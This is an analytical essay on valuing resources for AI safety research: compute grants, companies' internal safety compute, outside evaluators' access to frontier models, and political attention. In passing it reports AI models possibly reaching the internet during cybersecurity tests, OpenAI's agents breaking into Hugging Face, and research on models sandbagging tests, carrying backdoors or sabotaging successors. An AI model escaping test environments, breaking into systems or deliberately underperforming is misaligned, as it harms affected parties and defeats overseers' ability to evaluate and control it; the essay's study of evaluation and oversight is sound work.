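In 2021, headcount was the better guide to how much work was going on, because donors were spending only about 1% of their money a year. The total in dollars would have been more useful to a new donor estimating how much good an extra donation could do. After the crash, an analyst tracking commitments would have concluded that effort had halved, though most of the same people were still at work. But the fall in money was an early sign of the 2023 shortage, which the analyst could not have predicted from headcount.

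For 2026, funding per person is higher than ordinary costs can explain. Dividing $1.8 billion by about 1,540 people gives nearly $1.2 million each. Spreading Coefficient Giving's grants over two years reduces that to about $960,000, still three times what Forethought spends per person. Some of the extra money goes to fellows, academics and others missing from the staff count, some pays for computing, and some is still in grantees' bank accounts.

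## Putting a value on compute for safety research

Some of the money for AI safety in 2026 pays for compute, the processing power that researchers need to train, run and test AI models. If a nonprofit buys compute with a cash grant, the grant total already includes it. But some researchers receive compute directly. AI companies have given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes, and companies charge by the token. Computing time or model-usage credits that researchers get in place of cash are called compute grants. Lists of cash grants leave them out, and an analyst who wants to add them has four dollar figures to choose from.

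### One grant at four prices

Suppose an AI company gives a safety nonprofit $1 million in credits for running the company's models. The nonprofit had planned to buy $250,000 of the same usage with its own money.

The list price of that usage, which any member of the public would pay, is $1 million. It is easy to check, and a company announcing a gift will probably use it. It overstates the market price if large customers get discounts.

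The giver's marginal cost is what the extra usage adds to the company's bills. Companies don't publish this, but Anthropic's filing for its share listing allows a rough estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate the grant would cost about $146,000. The marginal cost could be much lower than this average if the chips would otherwise be idle, since the company would pay for little more than electricity, or higher if the company had to rent more hardware at current prices. The average also changes quickly. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent 88 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, so the same grant would have cost about $880,000.

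The forgone revenue is what the company could have earned by selling the usage to someone else, which depends on whether it has spare capacity. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If so, every token it gives away is one it can't sell. If it could have sold them all at list price, it loses up to $1 million in sales. But it also avoids some partner fees and marketing, which took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the net loss is about $810,000. The $146,000 cost of running the chips isn't an additional loss, because the company would have paid it either way. A company with spare capacity loses only the $250,000 that the nonprofit would have spent.

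The last figure is the amount of cash that would have been as useful to the researchers as the credits. The first $250,000 of credits replaces usage that the nonprofit was going to buy, which frees the same amount of cash for other uses, so it is worth its full face value. The other $750,000 covers experiments that the nonprofit wouldn't have paid for. If those credits are worth 20 cents per dollar to it, they add $150,000, and the whole grant is worth $400,000.

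| How the grant is valued | Amount |
|---|---|
| List price | $1,000,000 |
| Giver's cost, at Anthropic's 2026 average | $146,000 |
| Forgone revenue, if the company has no spare capacity | $810,000 |
| Forgone revenue, if it has plenty | $250,000 |
| Equivalent in cash to the researchers | $400,000 |

The giver's cost and forgone revenue are useful for judging how generous the company is. The cash equivalent is better for a neglectedness estimate because it is the amount a donor would have to give to help the nonprofit as much as the credits did, which here is $400,000. Full cost was the best rate for a researcher's year for the same reason. If the nonprofit would have bought all the usage anyway, the cash equivalent equals the list price.

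Only the recipient knows how much cash would be as useful as the credits, and a recipient hoping for more credits has a reason to exaggerate the amount. An analyst without that information can treat the list price as an upper limit, because researchers with cash could buy the same usage and usually have other options. The limit doesn't hold when a grant includes something cash can't buy, such as permission to study an unreleased model.

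The choice of valuation makes little difference to the grant total so far. If compute grants to AI safety were worth $50 million at list price, they would add that amount to the $550 million in grants for 2025, or about $7 million under the lower valuation. The crowdedness score would differ by only 0.06 points.

### Falling prices and growing models

If a company gives away $10 million of compute credits every year and the price of computation falls by 30% a year, the credits buy 2.9 times as much computation after three years, though their dollar value hasn't changed. If the contribution is measured in units of computation, this increase would lower the crowdedness score by 0.9 points in a field that had no other resources.

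The credits may still become less useful to researchers because the models they want to study are also growing. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or increasing about 5.3-fold per year and 147-fold over three years.

| The same credits programme | Now | After three years |
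|---|---|---|
| Dollars per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Computation it buys | 100 | 292 |
| Computation relative to training a notable model | 100 | 2 |

The dollar figure is enough to compare fields within one year. For a trend, the analyst should also publish the amount of computation, for the same reason that Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a wage. The comparison with the newest models matters only for safety work that requires training models of that size. Someone who studies how people react to a chatbot's advice doesn't need more compute just because the chatbot took more to train.

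Efficiency gains also make compute harder to value. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency. The same credits therefore complete about 1.7 times as many tasks, but part of that gain comes from using less computation per task.

Compute prices could also rise. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. At ten times today's price, $10 million of credits would buy what $1 million buys now, and a total in dollars would not show the drop.

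Some compute has no price in the year researchers use it, because a university bought the machines earlier. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American AI researchers about their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than researchers in industry, but they didn't report using significantly fewer GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation.) One reason is that 82% of the academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% in industry, and someone whose machine is already paid for may report a cost of zero. Counting only dollars would make academic work look smaller than it is. GPU-hours are an imperfect measure too, because an old chip does less in an hour than a new one, and academics may have had older chips.

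### Compute for safety teams inside companies

The largest amounts of safety compute are probably inside the AI companies, where no grant is involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July, which is a share of its compute for AI research and development and excludes compute for serving customers.

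Combining that share with the company's accounts gives a rough dollar amount. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million, or about $710 million a year at that rate. The share comes from one week, which may not be typical, and some internal use isn't research, so the true figure could easily be a few hundred million dollars higher or lower.

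Even so, $710 million is large compared with the estimates in earlier sections. Counting company staff at $600,000 each, including compute, gave $66 million to $227 million for all companies combined. One company's safety compute alone may be several times that. Adding $710 million to the $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026 lowers the crowdedness score from 3.5 to 3.2.

The estimate is so high that it raises doubts about what Anthropic counts as safety work. The field-growth list for 2025 gave the company 40 technical safety staff, which makes $710 million about $18 million per person. Either the company has many more safety staff than that, or a few projects use enormous amounts of compute, or the 6% includes work that an outsider wouldn't count, such as making a commercial model follow instructions. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*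 (2026) that the 6% relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, so it has had little reason to keep separate accounts for safety.

The $710 million is also a cost. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it could have sold its safety compute on the same terms, the forgone revenue would be nearly $5 billion a year, and adding that to the grants instead of the $710 million would lower the score to about 2.4. This revenue estimate is too high, because the company would have to cut its prices to sell so much more, and because compute that safety teams gave up might go to training new models instead of customers. The two valuations differ by more than $4 billion, while the difference for the $50 million of compute grants above is about $43 million. Cost is the better choice because it's closer to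 what a donor would pay to rent similar hardware.

### The case that compute is the binding constraint

Compute is the binding constraint on safety research if a shortage of it limits the work, so that more of the other inputs adds little. In that case, $100,000 of compute could achieve much more than $100,000 of salary, and a total that adds them dollar for dollar undervalues compute.

The best-known evidence is about universities. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That year, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models. Four GPUs aren't enough to train a large model from scratch, and academics may be unsure whether results from small models apply to large ones.

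The situation has since improved for some of them. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government scheme that gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top research universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national computers.

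Companies' own spending suggests the gap is growing. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. In six months, Anthropic spent more than three times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as all funders are expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

The small share of compute that companies give to safety is weaker evidence of a shortage. In 2024 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Safety's 6% share of compute is well below that, although budgets also cover salaries. But a low share proves a shortage only if safety teams have good experiments waiting for chips.

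Lacking compute is also different from lacking the money to buy it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is already in use, but an outside group with money can probably rent a share of it. Academics without cloud budgets therefore mainly lack money, which a safety funder could provide through a cash grant. Only projects at the scale of the companies' own training runs need more compute than the field's present budget can buy.

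### The case that people matter more

The main evidence on the other side is the survey by Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 410 complete and 123 partial responses between late spring and July 2022. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

Respondents were asked about the project they thought had contributed most to their field in the past five years. 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data.

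Respondents also chose what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. About half (52%) would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would have bought more or better compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data. A donor would therefore have helped most of these people more with cash than with compute credits of the same value.

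Gelles and colleagues also asked how often a lack of compute, data or people had made respondents change their plans over two years. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or people, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, so the shortage affected how people worked even when it didn't stop them.

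CSET concluded from the survey that compute isn't an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress. It warned that giving out large amounts could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because the researchers who already use a lot are the ones who want more. The heaviest users in universities were the most worried of any group.

The survey has three weaknesses as evidence about safety research in 2026. First, it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Respondents expected compute to matter less in the following decade than in the previous one. 59% strongly agreed that it had driven past progress, and 40% that it would drive future progress. That expectation looks doubtful so far, since four years later companies are spending far more on compute. Second, the survey covered American AI researchers in general, few of whom were likely to be working on safety. Third, Gelles and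 colleagues had contact details for about 31,000 people, so if they wrote to all of them, fewer than 2% replied.

Researchers also choose projects that suit the machines they have. One respondent wanted more compute but was deliberately choosing projects that didn't need it, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" like that. This suggests that questions about rejected projects miss the ones people never considered because they obviously needed too much compute. But if there really are that many good projects that need little compute, a shortage of it holds the field back less than it seems to.

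Some safety research is cheap to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project, run by AI agents, that used roughly $18,000 of compute, less than 6% of the $317,000 that Forethought spends per person in a year.

More recent evidence comes from MATS Research's interviews with safety organisations, some of which had money to hire but too few supervisors. They could have spent that money on compute, and presumably would have if compute had been the shortage. People are therefore probably the tighter constraint for most safety organisations outside the companies. Compute may well be the tighter constraint for the few groups that train or modify very large models, so an average across the whole field would not describe either kind of organisation accurately.

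### What Gan's model says about shifting compute

Gan asks which other activities an AI company should cut back if it has to use more of its compute for safety research. In his starting case, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. He chose these shares himself, though the 5% is close to Anthropic's 6%.

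The model covers a period of 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The risk of losing control of AI increases with capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, at a speed given by

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning, such as what the company learns by watching how its released models behave, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used for safety. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%. Capability research also has diminishing returns, and halving its share delays the end of the period by about four months, to month 22.

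Taking compute for safety research from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which also hurts customers, but leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability. The better source depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research has finished. If they could then use more than 63.5% of all the compute, the compute for safety research should come from customers now, because they would lose a lot if capability research finished late. If they could use less than that, some should also come from capability research.

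Gan limits customers' loss of services to 11.5% over the period. Within that limit, using a constant 14.8% of compute for safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more than a third of compute for safety at the start and less later reduces it to 51%, for the same loss of services. Early safety work takes less away from customers because the company has less compute then and its models are worth less to them, and the knowledge gained protects against all later risks.

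The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the early-heavy plan reduces it to 14% and the threshold stays at 63.5%. Other assumptions affect the threshold much more. It rises to 97.4% if capability research starts with 65% of the compute, and to 116% if 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Safety research always keeps at least 5% of the compute, so customers could never use more than 95%. Both thresholds are above that, so capability research should give up some compute however much customers can use.

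Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share spent on research could be low enough to change his conclusion.

The model's main limitation for calculating a resource total is that it contains no prices. Gan measures the services lost and the months of delay when compute goes to safety, and these can't be added to grant money. The square-root formula is the closest thing to an output rate, but he assumed it instead of estimating it from data. Nobody has measured how much more safety research gets done when a team's compute doubles.

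### Pledges and public schemes

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Recording a fifth of OpenAI's total compute as a safety resource would greatly overstate this pledge, because the company's compute has grown since then.

If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 chips running for all four years, and the company's total compute doubled every year, the pledge would cover 3.7% of the compute it used over the period. If the total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for his model, that share would be 0.4%. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so the company could have kept it by providing nearly all the compute in the fourth year.

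A pledge is therefore a forecast, like the commitments in the funding overhang. A yearly total should include only the compute that safety researchers used that year, which requires records of use. Anthropic's estimate for a single week, though flawed, is more useful for this than a promise of a larger share. Companies are under little pressure to publish more. Six AI and chip companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

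Public schemes show a similar gap between plans and resources. Gelles and colleagues described proposals to spend $2.25 billion on the NAIRR. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre that is still working out how the permanent version will run. The centre serves all AI research, so most of the award isn't safety funding. If 5% of it supported safety projects, the total for AI safety would rise by $1.75 million, about 0.1% of the grants expected for 2026.

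## Access to frontier models, which is granted and seldom sold

Compute credits pay for using a model that a company already offers. Researchers need the company's permission to examine a model's internals or to study a model before its release. This permission costs them little or nothing, so lists of grants leave it out.

### Depth, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that companies give to outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It separates what evaluators may do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and it distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself.

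| Depth | What the evaluator may do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the raw reasoning text, the safety filters off, or a version trained without refusals | Finding abilities that filters and refusals hide |
| Grey-box | Also train the model further on chosen data (fine-tuning), and see the probabilities of possible words and some internal activations | Drawing out behaviour that queries miss, and measuring it more precisely |
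| White-box | Also see and change all the activations, and choose the objective for fine-tuning | Tracing behaviour to its causes inside the model |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company can give white-box access without handing over the weights, by running the model on its own servers while evaluators work through an interface or on site.

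A company can share information about its training data, the deployed system's settings and tools, its own test results and its safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access by depth, information and time. In January 2026 they thought companies could already offer the middle level, grey-box access with substantial information. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for those methods came from models whose weights are public.

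Deeper access to a model can sometimes replace computation. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only send queries needs about a million answers to estimate that rate to within about 10%, which costs $10,000 at one cent each. If the evaluator can also see the probability of each word, one query gives the rate, so the extra access is worth about $10,000 for this test.

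For other tests, no realistic amount of computing would be enough. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at one cent each would cost $1.4 trillion. Charnock and colleagues write that white-box access makes some backdoors much easier to detect, while queries alone may miss them even if the evaluator has the full training data. They conclude that the aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", though they think extra depth or information can partly make up for a short deadline.

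### Why access has no market price

Companies sell the shallower kinds of access, so anyone can buy ordinary queries and customers can fine-tune some models. They limit deeper access because of concerns that more money wouldn't resolve. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, details of fine-tuning can help people get around a model's safeguards, and evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how between them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

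One evaluator's use of a model barely limits another's. A researcher who works full time for one nonprofit isn't available to a second, but both nonprofits can study the same model in the same week. It therefore makes no sense to divide the value of access among its users, as an analyst would divide a budget. Each additional evaluator does, however, increase the risk of leaks and the staff time needed for supervision.

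The company also chooses who examines it, which worries some experts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Paying for access wouldn't solve that, because an evaluator with money at stake is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, while the nonprofits Anthropic was talking to would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture's fee pays for its work, so it doesn't help an analyst put a price on access.

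Conditions on publication also affect how useful access is to the field. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

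Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. A finding that stays inside a company may still make its models safer, but other researchers can't build on it.

### Awards that researchers can't yet use

Being awarded access is also different from being allowed to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studied programs that give academics access to frontier AI, starting from the public pages of 15 programs as they stood on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified because they offered frontier models or AI computing, named academic or nonprofit researchers as recipients, published their terms, and were taking applications or planned another round. AI companies ran six of the ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or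 a consortium ran three. Most gave out credits or seats (user accounts), so the study mainly concerns whether researchers may use the models at all, not how deep their access is.

Two separate AI-assisted passes scored the documents on ten points. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for applicants but found only three across all the programs. The documents left out more about what happens after an award. Six programs didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. For eight or nine programs, depending on the pass, the public terms didn't clearly show how a researcher could get from the award to the intended work without further action by their institution.

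Lavinda calls the distance between an award and authorised use the "authorization gap". The count of eight or nine programs includes unclear cases, and the two passes agreed on only five of the ten programs for that question. The count is therefore better evidence that the terms are vague than that researchers get stuck between the two.

Lavinda did get stuck after receiving a 25-seat workspace for a research team at a US university. The university's policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda's request produced an automatic ticket, but the university had made no decision 18 days later and still hadn't replied when Lavinda published. Lavinda's own account of a single request can't show how common such delays are.

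To measure access, an analyst needs to count the people using it, not the awards. Anthropic's 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, announced in August 2026, are an upper limit on users, and presumably few went to safety researchers. Lavinda suggests that programs publish the share of awards that lead to any substantive use and how long that takes.

### How access changed in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations after transcripts suggested that its models might have reached the internet during tests. The models had run without the usual filters, though they still had their safety training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that outside evaluations of unreleased models had resumed under new conditions. Partners must normally keep tests off the internet, have the model try to escape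 the test environment first, check that each task is solvable, state the limits in every prompt and monitor runs as they happen.

The halt lasted at most 39 days, about a tenth of the year. Outside evaluators presumably kept drawing their salaries, so neither a staff count nor a grant total for 2026 would show it. If ten evaluators, each costing $560,000 a year, had nothing else to do during the halt, the field lost about $600,000 worth of work. The actual loss was probably smaller, since they could test other companies' models. Meeting the conditions also requires labor, and if preparation takes a fifth of an evaluator's time, the same budget pays for a fifth less testing.

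In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this, which is that evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Even deeper access or more time at that stage could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

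Reuters reported in October that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an AI research laboratory, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which looks like the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues hadn't found in January, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

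In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program but argued that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

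The narrower program still gives researchers much more time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Their visits came to at most 18 person-days, while Apollo's six people will have about 500 if they work full time.

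Access to frontier models barely changes a resource total. If METR's six people stay at Anthropic for a year, they and Apollo's team come to eight full-time equivalents, or about $4.5 million at $560,000 each. That is 0.25% of the $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026, and little of it is new, because these people already worked on AI safety.

### Zero, a substitute, or a multiplier

The simplest way to include access in a total is to count it as zero. This is right for models on public sale, because any researcher with money can use them and the total already includes the money. It is misleading for deeper access, because the field's total would be the same on 24 July, when Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations, as on 22 July.

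An analyst could instead value access by comparing the cost of a study with the cost of its nearest substitute, usually the same study on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations reveal that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. If the study costs $100,000 with access to a company's model and $300,000 on an open-weight model, which the researchers must set up and run themselves, the access is worth $200,000. This method works for questions about models in general, but not for a question such as whether one unreleased model would sabotage its successor. A study of a different model doesn't answer that question, so its cost can't be used to value the access.

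Access can also be counted as a multiplier on people's work. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, and 60 of them have access that triples what they achieve. The field then has the equivalent of 720 researchers (540 + 3 × 60), which lowers its crowdedness score by 0.16 points. A recruit without access adds 0.14% to that total (1 ÷ 720), while a recruit with access adds 0.42% (3 ÷ 720). The value of one more person therefore depends on which organisation hires her, which isn't reflected in the other two methods.

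If all 600 people had access and it tripled their output, a recruit who also had it would add 3 ÷ 1,800, or 0.17%, the same as if nobody had it. A multiplier that applies to everyone doesn't change neglectedness, however much good it does. With logarithmic returns, tripling everyone's output achieves as much as tripling the staff, which solves about 16% of the problem if each doubling solves 10%. Tripling the staff would take 1,200 more people, or $380 million a year at $317,000 each.

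The threefold gain is an invented figure, and the result depends entirely on it. If access raised output by only a tenth, it would be worth 60 people, or $19 million. Researchers could narrow the range with experiments, for example by giving equally skilled teams different depths of access to an open-weight model with planted faults and counting how many each team finds.

### Whether access needs its own column

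The same permission could be valued at nothing or at $380 million, so there is a good case for reporting access in its own column instead of adding it to the total. The entry could give person-months at each depth of access, along with the conditions. Apollo's pilot would be entered as 24 person-months, with access to selected models and training data and a right to publish subject to redactions. Keeping access separate also stops donors from concluding that more money could make up for lost access. But if depth, information and time can't replace one another, the column would need more than one number.

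One argument for counting access is that leaving it out of the total understates what companies contribute. Their staff prepare secure environments, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the company risks a leak. If the total omits this work and risk, a company that opens its systems to twenty evaluators looks the same as one that refuses them all.

The expenses are easy to include. If a company assigns five employees to work with evaluators, they add $3 million a year at the $600,000 each used earlier for company staff. Crediting the company with the value of the permission is harder to justify, because the permission only lifts a restriction that the company imposed. If permission counted, companies that publish their weights would be among the largest contributors to AI safety, since they let everyone study their models in depth, even if they publish for commercial reasons. 80,000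 Hours would classify that as indirect effort and leave it out. The company's expenses therefore belong in the total, and the permission belongs in the separate column.

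## Whether political and public attention is a resource

Nobody controls what voters worry about or what Congress discusses in the way a company controls access to its models, though either can determine whether a proposal on AI safety becomes law. 80,000 Hours includes some of this attention in its table, which equates 1,000 active supporters with one full-time staff member, or $100 per supporter. Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours in 2021, mentioned political capital, reputation and public support as possible additional resources but thought they could also count as "a special type of labour". His estimate covered only money and people.

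### Four ways to count the same campaign

Suppose a nonprofit spends $200,000 on a campaign about AI safety, and 50,000 people write to their legislators. If attention is an input, the letter-writers are a resource like money or staff. Valuing each of them at $100 would add $5 million to the field's total, 25 times what the campaign cost.

If attention is a multiplier, the letters do nothing by themselves but make other work more effective. For example, a think tank's draft bill may be more likely to get a hearing once legislators have heard about the problem from voters.

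If attention is an outcome, the $200,000 produced the letters. The total already includes that money, so adding the letter-writers would count the same effort twice.

If attention is only a sign of future resources, letters about AI safety matter because some of the people who write them may later donate or take jobs in the field. Their money and work count toward the total when they arrive, and until then the letters only help forecast it.

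Money is clearly an input because donors can allocate it, spending it leaves less for other uses, and sums from different donors add up. Money also rarely does harm just by being available. All four points are less clear for attention.

### Who controls attention, and whether it runs out

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". This scarce attention belongs to the audience, so an advocate can pay for an advertisement but can't make anyone think about it. The 50,000 letters also use up attention, because somebody in each legislator's office has to read them.

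Officials can allocate their own working hours, and an analyst can count those hours like anyone else's. Todd's "special type of labour" fits this case best, though counting hours may greatly understate the value of officials' work. He thought one member of the effective altruism movement in a senior White House job could achieve what might take thousands of others.

Individual officials and whole governments have limited attention. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments can deal with only a few issues at once. They ignore most problems most of the time and then react suddenly, so policy barely moves for years and then jumps. US budgets follow this pattern, with many tiny changes and a few very large ones. The neglectedness formula works best when each doubling of effort brings similar progress, but one doubling of attention might change nothing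 and the next might produce a law. A hearing on AI also takes the place of a hearing on another problem.

Public concern fades even if nobody uses it. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. An alarming event then makes people eager to solve it, but they lose interest when they realise what a solution would require of them. Agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic phase often survive it. A count of supporters therefore depends heavily on when the analyst takes it, while the surviving agencies' budgets and staff belong in the total whether or not attention is counted.

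John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best support for treating attention as a multiplier. Kingdon, another political scientist, thought that problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately. Occasionally they come together and open a "policy window", which advocates with a proposal ready can use before it closes. On this account, public concern and a good proposal each achieve little alone, and the proposal may be ready years before the public is concerned.

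| Position | Can someone allocate it? | Is it used up? | Does it add? | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Officials can allocate their hours, but nobody can allocate public concern | Hours are; concern fades | Hours do; concerns with different aims don't | Not in a simple sum, so hostile attention needs its own entry |
| Multiplier | Advocates can only time their work to it | It ends when the window closes | No, it scales other work | Yes, as a factor below 1 |
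| Outcome | Donors allocate the work that produces it | It is lost if interest fades | Only as progress towards the same goal | Yes, if a campaign makes a good law less likely |
| Sign | No | No | No, since several signs can point to the same future donor | Yes, if it predicts money for opponents |

Officials' time passes most of the tests for an input. Public concern fails the first test and probably the third, since two people can worry about AI for reasons that lead them to support opposite policies.

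### Pricing attention as advertising

The public relations industry has put a price on attention since at least the 1940s. Advertising value equivalence, or AVE, is what a news story's space or airtime would have cost as advertising. Watson (2012), in *Advertising value equivalence*, found an early example in a 1947 American textbook. A company had received 169,629 column inches of newspaper coverage in a year, which at an average rate of $1.06 an inch came to $179,806.74. The textbook halved this to about $90,000 to allow for unfavourable mentions and for stories that were only partly about the company.

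Later practitioners often did the opposite, multiplying the figure by 2.5 to 8 because readers supposedly trust news more than advertisements, a claim for which Watson cites no supporting research. The 1947 coverage could then be worth from $90,000 to $1.4 million, a sixteenfold range, or 2.4 points on the crowdedness scale.

In June 2010, 92% of delegates at a conference in Barcelona supported a set of measurement principles, one of which rejected advertising value equivalency (AVE) because it measures the cost of media space. The *4.0 Barcelona Principles Update* (2025), the current version from AMEC, the industry's international measurement association, calls AVEs invalid and recommends measuring the outcome and impact of communication instead.

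AVE is a cost rate, in the sense used for a researcher's year, but it is based on the price of advertising rather than of news coverage. Watson cites the objection that nobody can buy the space a newspaper reserves for its own stories, so advertisements and articles aren't substitutes. Paine (2019), in *RIP Ad Value Equivalency*, adds that AVE relies on list prices that advertisers don't pay, and that even a damaging story can't have a negative AVE. She suggests asking a firm that values a story at $5,000 to write a cheque for that amount.

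The method gives absurd results when applied to AI safety. It would count press coverage of the July break-in at Hugging Face as a large contribution to AI safety from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The coverage may well have helped the field, but its advertising price does not measure how much.

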